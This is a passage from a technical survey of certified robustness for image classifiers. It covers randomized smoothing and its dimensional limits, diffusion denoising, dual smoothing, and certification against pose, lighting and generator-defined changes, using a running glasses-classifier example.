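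The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. If all n copies get the same class, the lower confidence limit on that class's probability is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error rate. With α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, this limit is 99.993%, and the radius is 3.8σ. No photograph can get a larger radius with these settings, even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

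| Unanimous copies | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 | Time per ImageNet photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 1 s |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 110 s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 | 18 min |

Cohen and colleagues measured the 110 seconds with ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, and the other times scale in proportion. Drawing ten times as many samples adds only about 0.6σ to the limit. Much larger radii require a larger σ, which makes the images harder to classify.

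The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs. At 110 seconds each, certifying all of them would take one GPU about 64 days, and each new value of σ would take another 64 days. Cohen and colleagues therefore certified 500 photographs, which takes about 15 hours. Later researchers commonly do the same. With 500 photographs, a certified accuracy of 37% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a difference of one or two points between papers may be due to the choice of photographs. The 0.1% chance of a false certificate matters less. Correcting for it with a formula from Cohen and colleagues' paper lowers certified accuracy on 500 photographs by about one point.

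Answering takes much less computation than certifying, because the system only has to identify the winner of the vote. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, the ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per photograph, got 65% right and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it got 69% right and abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can bring the vote so close to even that a system drawing few copies will often abstain. The certificate guarantees that the winner of the underlying vote stays the same, but not that a small sample will be enough to identify it.

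### Accuracy on ImageNet

The first row of the table below ends at zero because the method cannot certify a radius above 0.95 with 100,000 noisy copies of the image at σ = 0.25. The other zeros have the same cause.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 2 | Certified at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
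| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The 37% that smoothing achieved at a radius of 1 in 2019 is still well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt reached in 2026, even though LipNeXt has two billion parameters and ResNet-50 has about 25 million. Smoothing therefore certifies more photographs for users who can accept probabilistic certificates that take 100,000 runs of the network each. LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take one run each.

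### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink as images grow

Averaging over Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius, which can be divided by √d to give an ℓ∞ radius, as before. At σ = 0.5 the largest ℓ2 radius is 1.91, which becomes 8.8/255 for a 32-by-32 colour image but only 1.1/255 at 256 by 256. Certifying 8/255 on the larger image would require a σ of at least 3.65, and typical noise would then be several times the difference between black and white.

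A different noise distribution might avoid this loss. Several researchers studied this possibility for all ℓp distances, which are computed by raising each change to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. The ℓ2 distance is the case p = 2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows.

For p above 2, Kumar and colleagues prove that the largest radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when the noise on each value is independent and follows the same distribution with a fixed variance σ². The proof constructs a base classifier that is easy to fool. In the two-class case with symmetric noise, it can look only at the average of all the values in the image. Averaging d independent noise values shrinks their standard deviation to σ/√d, but an attacker who adds t to every value moves the average by the full t. The classifier answers "glasses" if the average has risen by less than a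 threshold c, with c set so that this happens on a share p₁ of noisy copies. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, gives

c ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p₁)).

If the attacker adds slightly more than c to every value, "glasses" loses the vote. The ℓp size of this perturbation is c × d^(1/p), so no method that knows only the votes can certify a radius above

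σ / √(2(1 − p₁)) × 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

With p₁ = 99%, the certified ℓ∞ radius can be at most 7.1σ/√d, and Gaussian noise gives 2.3σ/√d. Using a different noise distribution with the same variance could therefore at most about triple the radius. For the glasses classifier at σ = 0.5, this would raise it from 0.67 grey levels to 2.0.

Some other distributions do worse than Gaussian noise. If each value's noise is spread evenly over a fixed range, the noisy images fill a cube, and the certified ℓp radius shrinks as 1/d^(1 − 1/p), which is 1/d for ℓ∞. A 256-by-256 color photograph has d = 196,608 values. If each value shifts by 1/d of the noise's range, the cubes around the original and shifted photographs share only 37% of their volume.

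Kumar and colleagues' main result does not settle whether noise that is correlated between pixels could do better. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a similar limit for every noise distribution. They consider noise that guarantees an ℓp radius of ε for all base classifiers whenever the winning class leads the vote by more than a share δ. For p above 2, the variance of this noise must grow at least as fast as d^(1 − 2/p) on at least 99% of the image's d values, and for ℓ∞ it must grow at least in proportion to d.

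The proof uses the fact that such noise must produce nearly the same distribution of noisy images before and after any permitted perturbation. If the two distributions differed too much, some base classifier could tell them apart, and its vote would change. The ℓp set contains many mutually perpendicular perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to ε × d^(1/2 − 1/p). The noise has to mask all of them, so it must be large in many directions at once.

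For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at 256 by 256 and a vote of 75% to 25%, the formula from Blum and colleagues requires a typical noise of at least 0.70 per value, or 177 grey levels. Gaussian noise would need σ of about 21, roughly thirty times as much. The constant in the bound may therefore be far too low, but both noise levels grow with dimension at the same rate. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞. Distances with p below 2 do not have this problem of noise growing with dimension. For ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, other researchers had already shown that a constant level of noise per value is enough.

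### Whether the ℓ2 radius shrinks too

For p = 2 the factor 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) is 1, so Kumar and colleagues' bound does not depend on resolution. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, nevertheless report that the ℓ2 radius scales as 1/√d. Their result covers continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin, which means that a noise pattern and its negative are equally likely. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the bound approximately as

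ℓ2 radius < (5/√d) × (the length that a share p₁ of noise patterns do not exceed).

The second factor also depends on d. Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, so the √d cancels and the bound is about 5σ at every resolution. At σ = 0.5 the bound is about 2.5, which is looser than the limit of 1.91 set by 100,000 samples. The ℓ2 radius shrinks as 1/√d only if σ falls as the image grows, keeping the total length of the noise fixed. Xia and colleagues plot the bound for this case, with σ = 1/√d.

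| Result | Distances | Noise distributions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | ℓp with p above 2 | Independent and identical for each value | Radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) at fixed σ |
| Blum and colleagues | ℓp with p above 2 | All | Noise variance must grow as d^(1 − 2/p) on 99% of values |
| Wu and colleagues | ℓ2 | Continuous and symmetric about the origin | Radius is at most about 5/√d times the noise length |

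Under the resampling rule, the ℓ2 radius must grow with the side length of the image, so a constant radius is still not enough. For smoothing, σ must therefore grow too.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the certified radius can grow with image resolution. If a classifier first averages every 2-by-2 block of pixels, noise with standard deviation 2σ shrinks to σ, because the average of four independent values has half their standard deviation. The large image then gets the same votes under noise of 2σ as the shrunken one gets under σ, so its certified radius is twice as large. As an example, they show a hummingbird under noise of 0.5 that is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56.

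The proof is correct, but it compares a photograph with its own shrunken version, so it doesn't show that an ImageNet classifier will tolerate seven times as much noise as a CIFAR-10 classifier. In their earlier comparison of the two datasets, Kumar and colleagues found little gain in the typical radius at equal noise, while Cohen and colleagues' figures show a somewhat larger gain. At σ = 0.5, half of the correctly classified ImageNet photographs had a certified radius of at least about 1.5, compared with about 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

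Neither comparison could have shown a sevenfold gain, because no radius can exceed 1.91 at σ = 0.5. A better test scales the noise with image width, so that noise of 1.0 on ImageNet corresponds to 0.14 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on either side of that value, and they got 83% of images right at 0.12 and 77% at 0.25. The ImageNet classifier got 67% right at 0.25 but only 44% at 1.0. Much of the accuracy gap between the two datasets must come from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The fall from 67% to 44% suggests that many of those classes differ in details that averaging would blur, such as the markings of similar dog breeds.

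A glasses classifier that detects sunglasses should therefore tolerate about eight times as much noise at 256 by 256 as at 32 by 32. One that detects wire frames probably won't, because shrinking the image nearly erases them.

### Removing the noise before classifying

The owner can put a denoiser in front of the classifier instead of training the classifier on noisy images. The certificate still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, and a denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a classifier. A poor denoiser lowers accuracy but can't make a certificate false.

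In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, so they are already trained to estimate the noise in a picture. The system passes each noisy copy through the diffusion model once, then through an existing classifier. It certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, up from 49% in 2019, and the paper reported the best results to date for ImageNet radii up to 2.

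A strong classifier seems to account for much of this gain. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same set-up, with a 256-by-256 diffusion model and BEiT-large, a transformer that classifies 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When Xia and colleagues combined a diffusion model with ResNet-50, they certified only 46.2% of images at a radius of 0.5. A ResNet-50 without a denoiser reached 54.0% after consistency training, which penalises a network for giving different answers to noisy copies of the same image.

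Later work addresses denoising errors. *DiffSmooth* (2023) proves that the denoised image lies close to the original with high probability, then smooths the classifier's answer again in that small neighbourhood. This reduces the effect of small denoising errors but requires extra runs of the classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* tests whether more denoising steps help. More steps give a cleaner image, but each random step adds variation between the noisy copies, and the certificate depends on the classifier giving the same answer across those copies. Taking five votes instead of one for each noisy copy raised certified accuracy at radius zero but lowered clean accuracy.

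*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the loss to the diffusion model, which systematically misestimates the noise, so denoised photographs differ from the clean ones used to train the classifier. The remedy is to retrain the classifier on deliberately harmful errors in the noise estimate. In September 2025 the paper claimed state-of-the-art ℓ2 certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though a later method may have surpassed it. Retraining gives up an advantage of the original method, which could use any existing classifier unchanged.

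All these methods add computation to each vote. The ImageNet diffusion model that Xia and colleagues used has 552 million parameters, about 22 times as many as ResNet-50, and it has to run on every noisy copy. If a GPU can denoise and classify 50 copies a second, certifying one photograph with 100,000 copies takes 33 minutes. Using 10,000 copies cuts this to about three minutes but lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ. For faces, the owner would also need a diffusion model trained on faces, since one trained on other pictures may remove the glasses along with the noise.

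### Voting on two halves of the pixels

Xia and colleagues split each photograph into two smaller ones. From every 2-by-2 block, the pixels on one diagonal go to the first sub-image and those on the other diagonal go to the second. Each sub-image gets its own noise and its own classifier, and the system adds up the two sets of vote shares. If the winning class has vote shares of at least p and q, the certified ℓ2 radius is

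R = (σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)).

When p and q are equal, the certified radius is √2 × σΦ⁻¹(p), 41% larger than ordinary smoothing gives for the same share. It is larger because the attacker has to change both votes. To overturn the combined result, the perturbation's ℓ2 lengths on the two halves must add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)). The smallest perturbation that meets this condition is split equally between the halves. Because the two parts are perpendicular, its total ℓ2 length is the sum of their lengths divided by √2.

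Alternatively, the system can keep the same radius and lower the noise by a factor of √2. The table compares ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 with dual smoothing at 0.18 and 0.36, using the better noise level for each radius. All networks are ResNet-50 classifiers tested on every hundredth ImageNet validation image.

| Training or denoising | Ordinary, radius 0.5 | Dual, radius 0.5 | Ordinary, radius 1 | Dual, radius 1 |
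|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 48.4% | 52.0% | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| Consistency training | 54.0% | 58.4% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 46.2% | 53.4% | 31.2% | 38.0% |

The gain of 0.4 points at radius 1 in the first row amounts to two of the 500 photographs. The biggest gains are in the last row, but the theorem doesn't cover them because it requires each classifier's vote to depend on only one half of the pixels. Xia and colleagues put the two noisy halves back together for denoising, so a change to one half can affect both votes. They justify this by assuming that a perturbation aimed at the classifier has little influence on the diffusion model. That may often be true, but a certificate has to cover perturbations aimed at any part of the system.

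At a radius of 2, they report up to 29.0% for dual smoothing and 0% for ordinary smoothing. Ordinary smoothing gets 0% because it used σ = 0.5, which can't certify a radius above 1.91. In the 2019 experiments, ordinary smoothing with σ = 1 reached 19% at a radius of 2.

Xia and colleagues say the method mitigates the curse of dimensionality. At a fixed σ, however, the gain is a factor of √2 at every resolution, so the method doesn't become more useful as images get larger. A linear classifier gains nothing, because each half of the image contains less of the difference between the two classes, and the resulting fall in the vote shares exactly cancels the factor of √2. The measured gains presumably arise because real networks handle weak noise on half the pixels better than strong noise on all of them. The method requires fine-tuning two classifiers and twice as many full-size runs, because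 the system enlarges each noisy sub-image to the original size before classifying it.

### Using more information than one vote

The limits above apply to methods that use only the base classifier's votes at one noise level. Votes at a second level can rule out some of the worst cases. Suppose the base classifier returns "glasses" everywhere except in a thin band around the photograph, where a single number z lies between −0.2 and 0.2. At σ = 1, noise pushes z out of the band 84.1% of the time, so the formula gives a radius of 1. But "glasses" wins the vote everywhere, because no perturbation can put more than 15.9% of noisy copies into the band. The radius is only 1 because the formula must also hold for another classifier with the same votes at σ = 1, whose answer changes at z = 1. At σ = 2, the first classifier returns "glasses" 92% of the time and the second only 69%, so a vote at that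 level distinguishes them.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* turns this idea into a general method. It samples the base classifier under two noise distributions and solves an optimisation problem to find the largest radius consistent with both results. Under what it calls mild assumptions, it can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows as √d, as the resampling rule requires. It needs these assumptions because the radius can't grow this way for every base classifier, and whether a trained face classifier satisfies them would have to be checked separately. The method also needs votes under both distributions and a further calculation for each photograph.

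Real photographs vary mainly in a limited number of directions, so a system can project each image onto those directions, discard the rest, and smooth what remains. A perturbation in the discarded directions has no effect, however large it is. Xia and colleagues note that a method of this type, published by Pfrommer and others in 2023, increases the guaranteed volume of the certified region. A larger volume doesn't imply a larger ℓ2 radius, because an attacker can still choose a direction that the system keeps. The method also assumes that the discarded directions carry little information about the class. For wire frames, the owner would have to check this assumption on real faces, as with block averaging.

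### Choosing the noise for the glasses classifier

Certifying a radius of 1.13 with 100,000 samples requires a σ of at least 0.30. At σ = 0.5, p₁ must be at least 98.8%, while at σ = 1 it must be at least 87.1%. More noise lowers the required p₁ but also makes the network's predictions agree less often, so the owner has to find the best σ by experiment.

Noise of σ = 1 does not hide even a wire frame completely. Painting out the frame in the earlier example changed the image by about 17 in ℓ2 distance. A detector given the exact appearance of both versions would confuse them only if the noise moved the image more than halfway from one to the other, which is over eight standard deviations. A real detector has to find frames of unknown shape and position on unfamiliar faces, so it will make many more mistakes, but the ideal detector's error rate is so low that a real one could still be accurate.

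The owner also doesn't need 100,000 samples to test a single radius. If the network gives every noisy copy the same label, about 50 copies are enough to certify a radius of 1.13 at σ = 1, and about 575 are enough at σ = 0.5. With 1,000 copies, certifying that radius at σ = 1 requires a little over 90% of them to receive the same label, while at σ = 0.5 at most two can receive a different one. The owner must fix the number of copies in advance, because stopping as soon as the count is high enough would invalidate the confidence limit.

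A reasonable trial is to train one ResNet-50 on noisy faces at σ = 0.5 and another at σ = 1, then certify 3,000 held-out faces with 1,000 noisy copies each. Scaling up the ImageNet timing gives a little over an hour of certification per network on a 2019 GPU. If the σ = 0.5 network answers correctly but many photographs fail by a few votes, the owner can repeat the certification with 100,000 fresh copies per photograph, which allows about 1,100 copies to be classified differently from the majority. If both networks often miss the glasses under noise, the owner can next try a diffusion denoiser trained on faces.

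## Certifying changes of pose, lighting and expression

Brightening a 256-by-256 photograph by ten grey levels changes it by about 17 in ℓ2 distance, roughly as much as painting out the wire frame in the earlier example. A glasses classifier certified at an ℓ2 radius large enough to cover the brightening would therefore have to ignore the frame. An ℓ∞ radius of 10/255 covers the brightening but not the frame's removal. However, turning a head changes individual pixels as much as removing a frame does. To certify such changes, the owner needs a perturbation set that contains them and few others.

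### Changes with a formula

A change of brightness adds the same number b to every pixel value, and the smoothing theorem applies to b just as it does to pixel values. The system adds random amounts of brightness with standard deviation σ, takes a vote, and certifies every change of b up to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.2 and 99% of the vote, the certified range is 0.47, or 119 grey levels in either direction, assuming the program doesn't clip values at black and white. The ℓ2 radius of 1.13 covers a brightness change of only 0.65 grey levels.

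Rotation is harder to certify than brightness because the rotated photograph has to fit the pixel grid again. The program computes each new pixel by mixing neighbouring old ones, so two rotations by 10 degrees give a slightly different image from one rotation by 20. The argument for brightness fails here because it requires changes that add up exactly. TSS, which Linyi Li, Maurice Weber and others published in 2021, instead computes an ordinary ℓ2 certificate at many closely spaced angles and bounds how much the image can change between them. If every certified radius exceeds that bound, the certificates together cover the whole range of angles.

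The angles have to be very closely spaced. If neighbouring pixels in a 256-by-256 photograph typically differ by 0.05, a rotation of 0.01 degrees changes the photograph by about 0.4 in ℓ2 distance. With a certified radius of 0.5 at each angle, covering 30 degrees in either direction then takes about 2,400 angles. By the resampling rule, this number grows with the side length of the image if the radius stays the same. TSS nevertheless reached 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations within 30 degrees. DeformRS and GSmooth, both from 2022, extended smoothing to more transformations. All three give probabilistic certificates, which Yuan and colleagues consider less desirable where safety is at stake.

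### Letting a generator define the change

A generative model can learn from photographs how to turn a neutral face into a smiling one, a change that no simple formula describes. Its generator is a neural network that takes a list of numbers, the latent vector, and outputs an image. The space of possible latent vectors is called the latent space, and moving through it may turn the head, lighten the skin or open the mouth. Many models also have an encoder, which finds a latent vector for a given photograph.

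The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one long network whose inputs are latent numbers instead of pixels. If five of these numbers may vary, the effective input dimension is 5 instead of 196,608. For the layer of 1,048,576 neurons in the earlier memory estimate, the linear bounds then take 21 MB instead of 825 GB. Even with 512 latent numbers, they take 2.1 GB. Splitting the input ranges also becomes practical, because cutting each of five ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, while doing the same with 35 ranges would give 10³⁵.

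The verifier still has to bound the classifier's neurons, and it must also bound those in the generator, whose last layers work at full image size. The neurons' values also vary more than in the earlier estimate, where a change of one grey level left about 1% of first-layer neurons unstable. A turning head can replace skin with background at thousands of pixels, which may leave a much larger share unstable.

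Several benchmarks in the verification competition have this form, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws another vehicle at a requested distance, as seen from a car, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the requested one. Only five inputs vary: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The pictures measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but both could be wrong about a real road.

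The distribution-shift benchmark joins a digit classifier to a generator that shears (slants sideways) a given MNIST digit. Its 792 inputs are the 784 pixels of the original digit and eight latent values that describe the shear. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers small camera movements inside a room, on images with 5,376 values.

### Following a line through the network

If the perturbation set is a straight line in latent space, a verifier can follow it exactly. Let t run from −1 to 1, and suppose a generator turns it into an image with two pixels:

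h₁ = max(0, t)

h₂ = max(0, −t)

A classifier then computes the score difference

m = 0.25 − h₁ + max(0, h₁ − h₂).

This is 0.25 for every t, so the answer never changes. The images run from (0, 1) through (0, 0) to (1, 0), but most verifiers enclose them in a convex set. Such a set contains every average of two of its members, so it includes (0.5, 0.5), where m is −0.25, and the proof fails.

If the two end images show the same head turned left and turned right, their average looks like a double exposure. The generator never produces this image, but a convex method has to include it in what it checks. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* gives this as the reason methods based on zonotopes, however fast, proved nothing in its experiments.

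A ReLU network bends a line only where a neuron switches on or off. In the example, every neuron switches at t = 0 and the network is linear on either side, so checking t = −1, 0 and 1 is enough to certify the whole line. Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced this method, ExactLine, in 2019. It produces many linear pieces on large images. If 1% of the neurons in the million-neuron layer switch once along the line, storing the layer's values at every bend takes 44 GB. The same layer at 64 by 64 would need 0.17 GB, because it has a sixteenth of the neurons and a sixteenth of the bends.

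ApproxLine, the method in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, saves memory by enclosing groups of short neighbouring pieces of a line in boxes, applying interval bounds to the boxes, and following only the longer pieces exactly. In the paper's tests on 64-by-64 CelebA faces, the generator had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676. Following every piece exactly often exhausted the GPU's 12 GB of memory. ApproxLine took less than 30 seconds to bound the share of a line on which the detector's answer held, and its upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average.

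To represent a turning head, the researchers drew a line from the latent vector of a photograph to that of its mirror image. For one such pair, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed constant along the whole line. It proved 30 constant along a second line, which added a moustache to another face. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that second line. The change on the rest is not necessarily an error, since new facial hair could reasonably alter the answer.

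Each of these proofs applies to a single photograph. The mirror trick also depends on the starting pose. Someone who looks straight at the camera also does so in the mirror image, so the line between the two images covers hardly any change of pose.

### Choosing directions instead of endpoints

Yuan and colleagues raise further objections to lines between two images. The second image may not exist, for example when the owner has only one photograph of a person. A line between two poses can pass through faces of a different gender. The images between a photograph and a copy rotated by 30 degrees might even include one rotated by 90 degrees.

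The GCert framework looks for directions in latent space that each change one property. It measures how strongly every pixel responds to a small change in each latent number, then factorises the resulting matrix to get perpendicular directions. Most of these hardly affect the image, but on CelebA-HQ about 35 change it noticeably. To change only the mouth, GCert takes a direction that moves the mouth and removes the part that would change the rest of the face. This could help the owner of the glasses classifier, since a smile confined to the mouth can't add or remove glasses.

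GCert also retrains the generator so that images change gradually along each line. A penalty pulls each intermediate image towards a weighted average of the two end images. On its own, this penalty would favour the double exposures that ApproxLine was designed to avoid, but the generator's usual training loss counteracts this by penalising unrealistic images.

GCert passes its lines to existing verifiers. For faces, it uses GenProve, a later version of ApproxLine, to check a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Yuan and colleagues changed one photograph in each of 100 pairs of CelebA photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives bounds on the share of changed versions for which the network kept its answer.

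| Change to one face | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Nose size | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened or closed, or glasses added | 60.3% | 69.7% |

The upper bound in the last row proves that the network changed its answer on at least 30% of those versions. The perturbation set for the glasses classifier would have to exclude adding glasses, because that changes the correct answer.

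A frame two pixels wide at 256 by 256 would be half a pixel wide in faces of this size. Yuan and colleagues could not certify CelebA-HQ images at 256 by 256. The largest images they certified were road scenes of 256 by 128 pixels, which have half as many values as the owner's photographs. They used an incomplete verifier on 500 of these scenes to check whether a network kept its steering decision as a generator added rain or fog.

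| Strength of the filter | Rain: scenes certified | Fog: scenes certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| 0.8 | 70.9% | 61.7% |

Four of the six figures don't correspond to a whole number of scenes out of 500, so they may be averages over several runs. Some failures may be due only to loose bounds.

Exact verification with GCert was done on a much smaller scale. It handled MNIST classifiers of up to six layers in under four seconds per digit and found that the least robust one tolerated rotations of 41 degrees on average. Yuan and colleagues emphasise that the computation required grows polynomially with the width of the network when its depth is fixed, but their worst-case formula raises the width to twice the number of layers. For a ten-layer network, doubling the side of the image quadruples the width and multiplies this worst case by 4²⁰, about a trillion.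 Real networks produce far fewer pieces than the worst case, but polynomial growth alone doesn't mean that the method will work on large photographs.

### Voting over generated faces

Randomised smoothing also works in latent space, without bounds on any layer. The system adds noise to a few latent numbers, generates a face from each noisy vector and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. The limits on ℓ∞ smoothing that tighten with image size don't apply, because the number of noisy values doesn't depend on resolution. Each vote requires one run of the generator and one of the classifier.

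In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) certified three off-the-shelf recognition models this way, ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet. Standard releases of ArcFace take face images of 112 by 112 pixels, and those of FaceNet take 160 by 160. All the test faces were synthetic images from StyleGAN, a widely used face generator with 512 latent numbers. The researchers varied these numbers along five directions and inspected many generated faces to decide how far they could move along each direction before the person seemed to become someone else.

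| Attribute | Largest change allowed, in latent distance |
|---|---|
| Smile | 0.8 |
| Pose | 0.5 |
| Age | 0.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 |
| Gender | 0.2 |

If δᵢ is the change in attribute i and εᵢ is its budget, the sum of (δᵢ/εᵢ)² over the five attributes must be at most 1, so they can't all change by their full budgets at once. The perturbation set is therefore an ellipsoid, which is longer in directions where large changes preserve the person's identity.

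Within this set, PGD left ArcFace with 84.9% accuracy on 5,000 faces and the FaceNet models with 76.9% and 71.0%. PGD's successful attacks relied on eyeglasses more than on any other attribute. FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, succeeded inside the set on only 3 of ArcFace's 5,000 faces, so testing with FAB alone would have made ArcFace look almost perfectly robust.

The certificates were computed for 500 faces, with 10,000 samples each. Pérez and colleagues call the certified accuracy within the set "remarkably low" and conclude that stronger attacks could fool the models. But certified accuracy is a lower bound, so a low value can't show that. This bound also applies to the vote over noisy faces, and the models had not been trained on such faces.

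The noise is another possible explanation. Suppose its standard deviation in each direction equals the budget. Certifying the whole ellipsoid then requires the right person to get 84.1% of the vote, if a single rival gets the rest. But in five dimensions, about 96% of the noisy faces lie outside the ellipsoid, where the researchers no longer trusted the face to show the same person. If the recogniser correctly noticed a new identity in those faces, the right person would lose the vote. Halving the noise brings 45% of the faces inside the ellipsoid but raises the required share to 97.7%.

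This conflict should affect the glasses classifier less, because it doesn't matter if the face seems to belong to someone else as long as the glasses stay the same. The owner would leave out the eyeglasses direction.

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, used latent smoothing to guarantee that a classifier treats people alike if they differ only in an attribute such as skin tone. Their method, LASSI, uses a generative model called Glow, which has as many latent numbers as the image has values and can reconstruct any photograph exactly. The perturbation set is a line through the photograph's latent vector, in the direction from the average face without the attribute to the average face with it.

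LASSI does not need to generate images during certification. The encoder runs once, and a small network turns the latent vector into a summary of 512 numbers. Adding noise along the line gives a bound on how far a smoothed version of the summary can move. Adding noise to the summary then gives a radius within which the final classifier's output does not change. If this radius is larger than the bound, the output is the same along the whole line. Both steps are probabilistic, and together they take up to six seconds per face.

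The next table shows the share of 312 CelebA faces, at 64 by 64 pixels, for which LASSI certified that a smile detector's answer stayed the same. Training for LASSI also pulls the summaries of similar faces together. The middle column shows results for a simpler remedy, which adds generated variants of each face to the training images.

| Attribute varied | Ordinary training | With generated variants | LASSI |
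|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% |
| Youth | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| Heavy make-up | 0.4% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Skin, youth and hair together | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% |

Accuracy was between 85% and 87% in every case, so the guarantee barely reduced it. The certification figures also count faces on which the detector is consistently wrong, so they are not certified accuracies, and a detector that always answered "smiling" would score 100%.

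Peychev and colleagues repeated the test at 128 by 128 pixels and report gains of up to 77%, apparently in percentage points. Scaling to 256 by 256 would require training Glow at that size and enlarging the summary network, whose first layer connects every latent number to 2,048 neurons. That layer would grow from 25 million weights at 64 by 64 to 403 million, which a modern GPU can easily hold.

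### From generated faces to real ones

All these certificates cover only images the generator can make. A new photograph of the same person with the head turned will almost certainly not be on the certified line. The generator may blur the frame of the glasses, produce a differently shaped ear or light the cheek wrongly, and any of these differences might change the classifier's output.

Glow's exact reconstruction guarantees that the original photograph is on the line, but not that the other points on it show what the same person would look like with paler skin. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their sets may miss images that a person would consider similar, and that the certificates may not hold in the real world. They suggest having people inspect the generated images, and expect better generators to make the certificates more meaningful.

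Yuan and colleagues reply that no such tool is meant to certify changes missing from the generator's training data, and that users won't mistake an unverified property for a verified one. Users worried about a particular change can add examples of it to the training data, and the researchers found that a few dozen are enough. This answers the charge of overclaiming if readers of the certificate know what the generator was trained on, but it doesn't help with changes that nobody thought to include.

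Their formal argument that GCert misses no changed image has a similar gap, because it depends on every such image corresponding to some point in latent space. The same assumption affects their comparison with DeepG, an earlier method that encloses the true pixel values of rotated digits. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the upper and lower limits on each pixel were 0.120 apart on average with DeepG and 0.075 with GCert. But GCert's limits enclose the rotated digits that its generator produces, so they could be narrower partly because they leave out some real ones.

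A direction may also change more than its name suggests. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their directions are still partly entangled, so changing one attribute also changes others, and that StyleGAN's training data are probably biased. If older people in those data wear glasses more often, the "age" direction may gradually add glasses. A glasses classifier that correctly detected this change would fail certification, and a classifier might pass because it missed the change. Making the directions perpendicular, as GCert does, doesn't rule this out. Yuan and colleagues measured independence only for geometric changes such as rotation and scaling, and relied on example pictures for faces.

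The choice of direction can make a large difference to LASSI's results. Peychev and colleagues also computed the pale-skin direction by training a linear classifier to recognise pale skin from latent vectors and moving at right angles to the classifier's boundary. With this direction, the certified share rose from 0.6% to 34.0% under ordinary training, and from 12.2% to 90.3% under training with generated variants. The two lines may differ in length as well as direction, so the figures don't show which is the better model of skin tone. A buyer told only that a model is "certified against changes of skin tone" would not know which of the two the seller had used.

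A margin in pixel space could extend the guarantee to real photographs near the generated ones. Suppose the glasses classifier has a single output score and a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a verifier proves that the score stays above 1.13 along the whole line. Every photograph within an ℓ2 distance of 1.13 of any generated face on the line then gets the same classification. This distance is small, since a generated face that differs from the real photograph by a root-mean-square error of five grey levels is 8.7 away from it.

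The owner can measure this gap before running any verification by photographing a few dozen volunteers with and without glasses, at several head angles and in different light. For each photograph, the owner searches the line for the closest generated face and records the distance. If the distances are mostly above 1.13, the certificate doesn't cover those photographs, and the owner has to rely on the classifier's measured accuracy on them instead.

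## Certifying against patches and certifying image segmentation

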